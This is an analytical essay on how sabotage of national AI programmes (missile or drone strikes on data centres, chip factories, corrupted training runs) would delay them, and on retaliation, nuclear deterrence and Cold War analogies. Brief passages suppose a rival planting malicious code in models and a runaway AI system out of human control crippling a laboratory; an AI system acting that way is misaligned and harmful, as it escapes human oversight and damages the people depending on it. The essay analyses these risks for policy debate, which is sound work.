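Putting a gigawatt of chips in one place makes it easy to train a large model there, but it also makes the target easy to find. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purporting to show the construction site of one such project and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. An Oracle executive says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company now prefers not to disclose where all of its Gulf data centres are. Secrecy may help against a militia, but buildings that use as much electricity as a city are hard to hide from a country with satellites.

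The UAE is now likely to spread the rest of its planned five-gigawatt campus over several sites, so an attacker would have to hit more targets to stop all of it. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, so a company does not need to keep all its chips in one building. But the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. The further apart they are, the more the owner must spend on fast links or the longer the chips must wait for data. The same trade-off kept Amazon's zones within 100 kilometres of one another.

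An attack on the electricity supply might stop training without damaging the chips. The owner could resume once it had repaired a substation or brought in generators, which might take weeks. The delay could be much longer if the attack destroyed large transformers, because manufacturers build many of them to order.

### Chips and the factories behind them

A data centre's chips are harder to replace than its building. They account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, and water or smoke can ruin them even if the building stands. They are also in short supply. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, says people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. Haranas also notes that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. The company could therefore easily afford to replace three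 damaged sites, but it would have to get the chips ahead of other buyers or take them from its own new sites.

After an attack, a government could use existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an American crash programme that uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to channel chips into one project. Washington could presumably use the same law to take over chips already in other companies' data centres. Replacing the lost computing power would then take as long as moving software, and perhaps some hardware, which might be weeks. Whoever had been using those chips would lose access to them.

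A country that imports its chips cannot recover so easily. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless the US government extends the arrangement or they become American companies. No rival's chips yet match Nvidia's best for training, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approval. If a strike destroyed Stargate UAE after that date, how quickly it recovered could depend on officials in Washington.

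The chip factories are the hardest part to replace. Taiwan is central to AI chip production, and a factory for the most advanced chips needs extremely specialised machines and staff. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and, even without an attack, did not begin volume production there until late 2024. Losing the main factories in Taiwan could set back every programme that relies on them by years.

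An attack on a chip factory would do little harm to an AI project that already has its chips. A state that feared an intelligence recursion within three months would gain almost nothing by stopping chips that were due next year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention insiders tampering with chip factories as a form of covert sabotage, but this would mainly affect later projects, and it would also hurt companies around the world that are unconnected to the rival.

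### Model weights, data and know-how

Weights are the easiest part of an AI programme to protect from destruction. If a model consists of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, the whole file is two terabytes, and an ordinary commercial link of ten gigabits per second can copy it to another city in about 27 minutes. A project in the middle of training must also save the running averages that the training software needs to resume. If that brings the total to 12 bytes per number, the copy takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. A developer that sends a copy to a distant site every day would lose at most about a day's training if a missile destroyed the data centre.

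A backup copy has to be far away, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain discovered. Some of Oracle's customers are discussing "digital embassies", which would let them move their systems to another country while keeping control of them. A small state might want to keep its model weights in one, but it would have to trust the host country.

Extra copies also make theft easier. A developer that spread copies across ten sites to survive missiles would have to guard all ten, so a developer worried mainly about destruction will want more copies than one worried mainly about theft.

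Copying gives less protection against tampering because the copies may contain the same fault. Suppose saboteurs begin to corrupt a training run in its third week and the developers notice in the eleventh. If the developers return to an earlier saved version, as Abecassis suggests, they lose about eight weeks of training. They also need to have kept a version from the third week and to know when the corruption began. If they can't tell, they may have to start again or accept a worse model. An attack like this could delay a well-backed-up project for longer than a missile strike on one of its several sites.

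Training data can be copied just as weights can, though there is more of it. A petabyte (a thousand terabytes) would take a little over nine days to copy over the same link. Developers can collect public text again if they lose it. Records of what human experts told the model during training, and data that earlier models generated at great expense, would be harder to recreate, so they are the most worth copying.

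Algorithmic knowledge is spread among thousands of people, many code repositories and a large published literature. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include deleting code on their escalation ladder, but this would be a nuisance to a company with backups. Researchers can also keep improving their methods while a data centre is out of action. If training becomes about three times more efficient each year, as one reader of Delaney's post supposed, a programme that lost 40 percent of its chips could make up the loss through efficiency gains alone in less than six months, though its rivals would be improving too.

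Most staff would probably survive an attack on a data centre, because few people work in one and most researchers work elsewhere. Losing the engineers who know how a particular cluster behaves could still slow repairs. A programme might also lose staff in a crisis without any violence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would necessarily be Chinese nationals. If China sabotaged that project, American officials might well exclude them and so damage its expertise more than the sabotage did.

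### How long a delay one attack could buy

If an attack destroys 40 percent of a programme's computing power, and replacing it takes 12 months, the programme has 60 percent of its computing power until then. If progress is proportional to computing power, it does 7.2 months' worth of work in those 12 months, so the attack has delayed it by 4.8 months.

A project near completion would lose slightly less time. If it had six months of work left, it would finish in ten months on the surviving chips, before the replacements arrived, a delay of four months.

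Progress probably falls somewhat less than computing power does, because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, losing 40 percent of the chips reduces speed to 77 percent of its previous level, and the delay is about 2.7 months.

| Situation after losing 40 percent of the programme's computing power | Delay to the project |
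|---|---|
| 12 months of work left, speed proportional to computing power | 4.8 months |
| 6 months of work left, speed proportional to computing power | 4 months |
| 12 months of work left, speed falls only to 77 percent | 2.7 months |
| Owner moves chips to the project from other uses | Time to restart, perhaps weeks |
| The lost chips were the only ones that could train the model | 12 months |

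The last two rows matter most because they depend on how the owner arranged its chips before the attack. Suppose the programme has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for its superintelligence project and the rest to answer customers' questions and run smaller experiments. If an attack destroys 40 units, the owner can still give the project its full 50 and cut everything else to 10. The project then loses only the time it takes to restart, while the banks, hospitals and shops that rely on the other computing power lose most of their service.

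The table also unrealistically assumes that the programme is not growing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If a programme's computing power also doubles every year, and chips already on order still arrive after the attack, losing 40 percent sets the stock back to where it was about nine months earlier. But a year after the attack, the programme has 1.6 times its original computing power instead of twice as much, so it is only about four months behind its plan. After two years it is less than two months behind. A rival that wanted a lasting delay would have to attack the new sites as well.

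A delay of four or five months would help the saboteur much more during an intelligence recursion. At the tenfold speed that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use as an illustration, 4.8 months would bring four years of ordinary progress. But the saboteur would have to hit the chips running the recursion.

### Would burying the data centres help?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country cannot escape sabotage by building underground. They say construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard data centre, "amounting to several additional years", and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for these figures.

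The time estimates are at least consistent with each other. If an ordinary data centre takes a year to build, three to five times as long means two to four extra years. If it takes 18 months, as seems possible for the first part of Stargate UAE, the extra time is three to six years. No government has built a gigawatt AI data centre underground, so nobody can check the multiple against a completed project. Reuters could not determine how much underground sites would add to the cost or timetable of the UAE's plans.

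The paper's $300 billion estimate is believable only for a project several times the size of Stargate UAE. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that sum would buy ten gigawatts above ground. Chips cost the same underground, but the building, power and cooling cost more. Suppose these make up $10 billion of the $30 billion, which is a guess, and that burying the site triples their cost. Five gigawatts would then cost $250 billion, compared with $150 billion on the surface, and excavation would account for well under half of the total.

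Builders might also avoid much of the digging, since companies in the United States, China and Europe already have data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, such as the military's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that smaller underground data centres exist, but argue that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder, and that a buried site would be very difficult to expand if the project suddenly needed ten times as many chips. This argument is stronger than their figures, because a gigawatt of electricity turns into a gigawatt of heat, and the owner has to bring in the power and remove the heat through equipment on the surface.

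An attacker could stop a buried data centre by destroying its power lines or cooling equipment on the surface. The chips would survive, though, and the project could resume once engineers had repaired the damage. Burying a site could therefore cut the delay from a year to weeks or months.

The claim that insiders and hackers would still threaten an underground site is the easiest to accept. Rock does not stop an employee from spoiling training data. Stuxnet reached centrifuges in Iran's underground enrichment halls, which is some evidence that building underground does not keep malicious code out. A government could search its staff more carefully and cut the site off from outside networks, but it could do both on the surface as well. A long construction period also gives saboteurs more time to tamper with the equipment before it goes underground.

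The strongest objection to burying an AI project's facilities may be that it would take too long. If Christiano is right that AI will greatly speed up AI research within a year or two, a government that began digging now would probably finish too late to protect its project.

### Weeks or years

No one has attacked a frontier training run with missiles, so estimates of how far an attack would set a programme back are rough. They also depend on preparations that an outsider may not know about.

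| What the programme loses | Likely setback |
|---|---|
| The newest weights, with a recent copy at a distant site | About a day |
| Electricity or cooling at one site | Weeks, or many months if large transformers are lost |
| A training run that saboteurs have quietly corrupted | Weeks, or longer if developers notice late |
| One of several training sites, with chips to spare elsewhere | Weeks |
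| Staff with rare knowledge of one cluster | Months |
| The only site able to train the model | About a year, perhaps two |
| The factories that make the most advanced chips | Several years |

Few attacks would both disrupt a national AI programme immediately and set it back for years. Destroying the only site that could train the model comes closest, which gives a government good reason to have a second one. Destroying chip factories does lasting harm but leaves the current project running. If a rival's AI were about to begin recursively improving itself, a saboteur would mostly be choosing among attacks that delay the project by weeks or months.

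An attacker could strike again when the owner rebuilt, as Iran did in Bahrain, where the April damage took down what was left of the cloud region. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and renewed Iranian threats. Companies may stop building if the attacks continue. But to hold back a superpower's programme for years, a state would have to keep striking it, and each strike would give the victim another reason to hit back.

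## Could the attacked state strike back?

A state whose AI programme is attacked can rebuild it, retaliate, or do both. Rebuilding reduces the attacker's gains, while retaliation increases its losses. Nuclear strategists could easily distinguish the two, because a submarine that survived a first strike could destroy the enemy's cities but could not restore its own country's.

A state can deter sabotage by making it less likely to work or by threatening greater retaliation. In the earlier example, a state would lose 100 if its rival reached superintelligence and expected to lose 30 through retaliation for sabotage. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 80 percent and sabotage works half the time, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 40, so it attacks. The rival could deter it by spreading out its chips until sabotage worked only 30 percent of the time, which would cut the benefit to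 24, less than the 30 the attacker expects to lose. Or it could leave its chips in place and raise the expected loss from retaliation above 40. A programme that could recover in weeks would be a poor target, but its owner has a second strike only if it can also hurt the attacker.

### Four ways to retaliate

The victim could sabotage the attacker's AI projects. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and loses that lead to Chinese sabotage. If American hackers then delay the Chinese projects by six months, the United States regains it. Most punishment leaves the victim no better off, but this kind would also cancel the saboteur's gain.

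Retaliation in kind deters only a saboteur with valuable AI projects of its own. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. For the same reason, destroying Russian data centres would hurt Russia little and gain the United States almost nothing. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russian AI.

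The victim could also use whatever AI models it had left, for example to search the attacker's networks for weaknesses. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers would fit in the memory of about eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each, so an attack that stopped a training run could easily leave enough chips to run many copies of an older model. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), proposes that governments track how fast a country can produce model output of a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect its chips to national use in an emergency. Both measures would help governments estimate how much a country could do with its surviving models.

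This form of retaliation depends on data centres, so the attacker could weaken it, perhaps without destroying anything. Delaney points out that China might plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust the models with sensitive military work.

An attacked state would not need its AI programme to retaliate against targets outside AI, such as ports, satellites or military bases. It could use missiles or hackers, and it could choose targets that the saboteur values more than its data centres. In the extreme case, it could use nuclear weapons.

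### Why sabotage does not disarm the victim

A missile in a silo is both a target of a nuclear first strike and a means of retaliating against it. A state's hackers, missiles and submarines are not housed in its AI data centres, so even if a saboteur destroyed every AI chip in the country, the state could still retaliate with nearly all of those forces.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, has a formula that helps show why this matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to carry out and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal. The attacker gains V if the strike succeeds and suffers damage D from retaliation if it fails. Striking first is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently, V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

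With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 when π is 0.1, more than 1,020 when π is 0.5, and only about 122 when π is 0.9. An attacker thus has a strong reason to strike early and with everything it has, because each extra silo it destroys makes retaliation less likely. A saboteur has no such reason, because hitting a tenth data centre after the first nine might delay the rival further but would not protect the saboteur from the rival's missiles.

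Sabotage delays an AI project whether or not the victim retaliates, whereas the formula assumes that the attacker gains nothing unless it escapes retaliation. A saboteur therefore has less reason than a nuclear attacker to attack massively, but it may be willing to attack even when it expects retaliation.

The paper concludes that in a race to AGI "there is no credible threat of a second strike". This doesn't rule out retaliation earlier in the race, because the first strike it refers to is reaching AGI. The paper treats that as decisive, assuming that it brings absolute domination and leaves the loser with nothing to retaliate with. Until then, the laggard still has all its weapons. If the assumption is right, the laggard can carry out its threats only before its rival reaches AGI, which gives it a reason to act on them early.

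Data centres may also become less separate from weapons. If armed forces come to depend on AI for hacking, targeting or missile defence, destroying data centres will weaken their ability to retaliate. An attack on an AI project would then look more like a first strike, and the attacked state might feel pressure to respond before it lost more.

### When there is nobody to punish

Even if a saboteur cannot disarm its victim, it may be able to hide its identity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fear of anonymous sabotage can discourage a project, but the victim cannot retaliate unless it has some idea who was responsible.

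In the earlier example, the state attacked once it thought its rival had more than a 60 percent chance of success. If hiding its role cut the expected loss from retaliation from 30 to 10, it would attack once that chance passed 20 percent. A victim that could not identify its attacker would therefore deter attacks far less effectively, however many missiles it had.

AI systems could make the problem worse, because nobody may have ordered the attack. The political science newsletter hegemon argues that an AI system out of human control has no territory, people or industry to threaten. One reader commented that he worried more about governments using AI to harm others while denying responsibility. If a runaway system crippled an American laboratory, Washington might have nobody to punish. It might also blame Beijing, which would find it hard to prove its innocence.

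### Osirak and Stuxnet

Nobody has openly attacked a great power's AI projects, so the best evidence on how victims respond comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. Iraq still had its air force, but it was at war with Iran and did not attack Israel in return. It responded by building a larger programme in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is not a very reliable witness, since some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong.

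The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in a 2011 study that Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor had mixed effects. It gained Israel time and forced Iraq onto a harder technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, which was what Israel had feared. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. A government that had treated AI as a commercial matter might similarly respond to sabotage by starting a secret state project.

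Stuxnet is closer to the kind of sabotage MAIM would rely on. The worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant break while their instruments showed nothing wrong. It probably destroyed about 1,000 machines. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but that other experts were more sceptical. Iran soon replaced the broken machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing.

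Iran had no reason to retaliate while its engineers thought the centrifuge failures were accidents, but it probably did later. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and between 2011 and 2013 others repeatedly blocked the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks. Neither target had anything to do with centrifuges, and the motive is uncertain because Iran was also facing heavy sanctions and a separate cyberattack on its oil industry.

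### The strikes on Iran since 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June, hitting Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months. A Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites.

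More than a year later, none of these estimates looks quite right. In late October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. That is much longer than a few months, but the early estimates were of how fast Iran could rebuild, and it may have chosen not to, since few governments would rebuild a plant under threat of further attack. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, Trump has repeatedly said he is considering more strikes.

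After the strikes, it was still unclear what had happened to Iran's uranium. Before the war Iran had declared 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough, by the IAEA's usual yardstick, for about ten bombs if enriched further. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimated that retrieving the uranium would take weeks, if not months, with special machinery and protective suits. In November 2026 Iran's Mehr News Agency quoted Grossi as saying that the IAEA had lacked continuous knowledge of the stockpile for about 18 months. A saboteur who destroyed a data centre could similarly be unsure whether copies of the model survived.

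Iran also retaliated with weapons that did not depend on its nuclear sites, so it could strike back even with its enrichment plants in ruins. In June 2025 it fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and, after giving warning, 14 at an American air base in Qatar. The response in 2026 was much broader. Besides the drones that hit Amazon's data centres, Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 early warning aircraft and struck five refuelling tankers at bases in the Gulf, according to an essay reposted on the blog bakherad (2026). The E-3 cost about $300 million, and its loss left the United States with only 15.

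Iran's ability to retaliate had itself become a target. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that Iran had been building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" for its nuclear programme, and the White House claimed to have crushed Iran's military as well as its nuclear facilities. So separating a programme from the weapons that protect it does not guarantee a limited war, because an attacker that fears retaliation may attack both.

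Iran also responded without weapons. It has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites, and Mehr reports that it refuses to discuss their return while Trump threatens more attacks. According to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, now considers it necessary to study withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This weakens the case for MAIM, whose defenders hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections. In Iran the attacks had the opposite effect. A state might respond differently to a threat than to an actual attack, but an early, mild attack meant as a warning would be closer to an actual attack.

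Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States had thousands and Israel almost certainly had some. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be much riskier, because the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear retaliation for sabotage

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the people or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, or on their nuclear forces, command systems or warning systems. Because the passage does not specify the weapon, a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could qualify. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept a narrower version of this position. China, by contrast, has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

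A cyberattack on the power grid that killed thousands of Americans might well meet the 2018 review's description, but sabotaging a training run almost certainly would not. A missile strike on an isolated data centre falls between these cases, because it would hit American infrastructure but kill few people. A Chinese planner couldn't tell from the review how Washington would respond, and the wording was probably vague on purpose.

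Even a small chance of nuclear war could be enough to deter sabotage. The expected loss of 30 in the earlier example could represent either a 60 percent chance of retaliation in which the saboteur loses 50 or a 0.3 percent chance of a nuclear war in which it loses 10,000. If sabotage raised the chance of nuclear war to 1 percent, the expected loss would be 100, which is as much as the saboteur fears losing from its rival's superintelligence, so sabotage could not be worthwhile.

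A threat to answer an attack on a data centre with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. Under mutual assured destruction, a president deciding whether to retaliate would already have lost American cities. After a data centre attack, the cities would still be standing, and a nuclear reply would put them at risk over a delayed AI project. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, but a president would still have strong reasons to break that commitment.

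Limited retaliation is more credible, partly because it is less dangerous and partly because sabotage can happen again. A victim that sank a ship or disabled a rival's data centre might protect its next project from another attack.

Resolve also matters. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run greater risks. In a crisis over AI, that could favour the saboteur, which might believe its survival as an independent state was at stake, while the victim would be defending a chance to get further ahead.

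### Could AI defeat a nuclear second strike?

The nuclear backstop may not last. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways a state could overcome a rival's second strike. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could make each of these possible.

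In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale makes a detailed case for this fear. He imagines the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading country uses AI to design satellites, interceptors and more accurate warheads so cheaply that it can deploy them in huge numbers. It then attacks without warning in peacetime, when the victim's bombers and mobile launchers are at their bases and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while its leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. Pimpale thinks the leading country would need two to five years to become capable of such an attack after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

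Submarines are the main obstacle for the attacker. Winter-Levy says that each could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would achieve very little. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The attacker also has to find all of them at the same moment. If it has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of five submarines, it finds all five about 77 percent of the time.

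| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 5 | Chance of finding all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Missile defence would have to deal with the rest, and Pimpale says it makes the whole scheme viable. He calls current defences grossly inadequate, since the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If one submarine launched 200 warheads and the interceptors failed independently, the defender would need about 11 per warhead, or 2,200, to have a 97 percent chance of stopping every one. That is fifty times the present number, but Pimpale expects AI to make it affordable. He also envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the others.

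Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that any leader could be confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target, and the victim could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines underwater, cover roads with netting or build dummy launchers. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese warhead. He might not believe the report, and even if he did, he might not risk American cities on it. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

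They consider cyberattacks on command networks perhaps the most plausible danger. A bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from bombs, but its occupants still have to get orders to the submarines. *Against racing to AGI* adds that autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear weapons especially quickly, leaving less time to respond.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Pimpale thinks the leader's AI would let it defeat each countermeasure faster than the victim could invent another. Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI progressed faster than states adapted, especially if the breakthrough was in analysing intelligence that a country had already collected. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or underwater sensors, but might not notice better software.

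Submarines take decades to replace, whereas a crew can hide a truck under netting in hours. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of the Columbia class, the next American submarines to carry nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration and say that nobody has a sound way to predict how much AI will speed up science. Ten times seems high for a field that depends on experiments at sea, which are hard to speed up.

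There is less reason for AI deterrence if submarines remain hidden, because a state that falls behind in AI then has less to fear from the leader's superintelligence and less need to sabotage it. If Pimpale is right, the lagging state's second strike will protect it only until the leader is ready, so the lagging state will be tempted to act while its nuclear threat still works.

The attacked state could also try to make its nuclear forces harder to disarm. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more long-range weapons to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. A government afraid of losing its command system might go further and let a machine launch the missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions as a precedent,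 and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but there might be nobody to stop a launch if the machine misread an attack on a data centre.

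## Should AI infrastructure be kept exposed or built to survive attack?

A government that fears an attack on its AI programme can protect its data centres as well as the missiles it might use to retaliate. People disagree about whether it should protect the data centres, and both sides can cite the Cold War. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the superpowers limited their missile defences because they thought defences upset the balance between them. By analogy, the United States and China should agree not to harden their data centres. But the superpowers also put missiles in submarines and buried silos, which made a surprise attack pointless. By that analogy, a government should disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure.

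### What the ABM Treaty limited

The treaty covered anti-ballistic missile systems, meaning interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads, along with their launchers and radars. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defenses. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose a silo field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of finishing it.

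Supporters of the treaty thought that defending cities would lead the other side to build more missiles, as Kent's study had predicted, and might tempt the defender to strike first. The argument was not accepted immediately. When McNamara explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, Kosygin replied, by McNamara's account, that defence was moral and offence immoral.

The treaty let each side monitor the other by satellite and forbade deliberate concealment. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. A radar of that size takes years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to respond.

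George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He wanted to be able to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the type that makes a first strike most tempting. But no immediate arms race followed. The two countries had agreed in May 2002 to cut their deployed warheads, and they agreed to further cuts in 2010.

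In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several weapons intended to evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and blamed the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia might have built some of them anyway. The 44 American interceptors could not have stopped a Russian attack with more than a thousand warheads, so Russian planners were presumably worried about what the United States might build next. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, intended to stop attacks by major powers too.

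This history gives modest support to the idea that defences provoke rivals. It shows more clearly how an agreement to stay exposed can fail, since the United States left the ABM Treaty because it feared third countries. Data centre owners already have similar fears, given Iran's use of drones in the Gulf. An AI pact could follow the treaty and allow light defences that could stop a few drones but not a superpower's attack. But the United States withdrew because it found even the limited defences allowed by the treaty inadequate.

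### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make such strikes a permanent institution. He admits that both superpowers explored weapons and plans for escaping this condition, but says senior leaders always recognised that large nuclear strikes would be futile. That account is a little too simple, given how hard the United States worked to track Soviet submarines. Still, MAD survived because neither side's efforts to escape it gave that side enough confidence to attack.

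Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress and try to reassure each other about how they would use it. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on AI development and its dangers, and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. He considers resilience the most important part. The United States would conceal, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and build in spare capacity. It would also keep many different ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack it unpunished.

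He extends resilience to society as a whole, which includes protecting power and water systems better and practising how to work when they fail. He expects the main danger to be a growing series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, and threatening Chinese data centres would do little about those. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that a country that handles AI accidents well might eventually overtake one that reached advanced AI first. Leaders who believed this would be less afraid of losing the race.

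Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy takes its name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to fire back at once. On the podcast episode RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains that they are thinking of the gradual shift from 1950s fears of surprise attack to reasonable confidence in the late 1960s that both arsenals would survive. Crises became less intense because leaders could safely wait. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says the system became more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings.

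Frelinger and Mueller compare the AI competition to shooting rapids because governments have little control over the speed or direction of the technology, and much of the task is to get through without capsizing. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop countermeasures to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these appear. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. With good countermeasures, the United States could protect itself from China's AI-enabled weapons without attacking the facilities where China developed them.

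Recent fighting shows why a government might not want to rely on exposure to deter attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Russia's data centres were within reach of Ukrainian drones, but this had not stopped Russia from attacking Ukraine's. But the two countries were already at war, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether exposure would restrain rivals at peace.

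### Why missiles allowed both lessons

The ABM Treaty was compatible with a secure second strike because it restricted the defence of cities but still let each superpower protect its missiles. Each left its cities exposed, so its government had something to lose, and protected its missiles, so it could retaliate. Under the treaty, both countries could hide submarines, bury silos under more concrete, and even place interceptors around a silo field.

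An AI project is both the asset its owner stands to lose and the threat its rival fears, so a government cannot leave the asset exposed while protecting the threat.

| | If its owner leaves it exposed | If its owner protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The owner has a strong reason not to attack | The owner may be readier to risk war, and the rival builds more missiles |
| Missiles | The owner fears being disarmed and may fire early | The owner can afford to wait in a crisis |
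| AI project | The rival can stop a bid for dominance, but the owner fears sabotage | The owner fears sabotage less, but the rival can no longer stop the project |

Mazarr's charge of inversion is strongest against a pact to leave data centres unprotected. If data centres are like missiles, the nuclear equivalent would have been a ban on silos and submarines, which would have made both superpowers much more afraid of a surprise attack.

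MAIM's defenders can answer that a data centre is not a retaliatory weapon, since a country that lost one would still have its missiles. They can also say that an AI project is more like a missile shield, since a superintelligence might design one, so keeping the project vulnerable would serve the same purpose as the ABM Treaty. This is a good answer for projects that could produce such a shield, but perhaps nobody will know in advance which projects those are.

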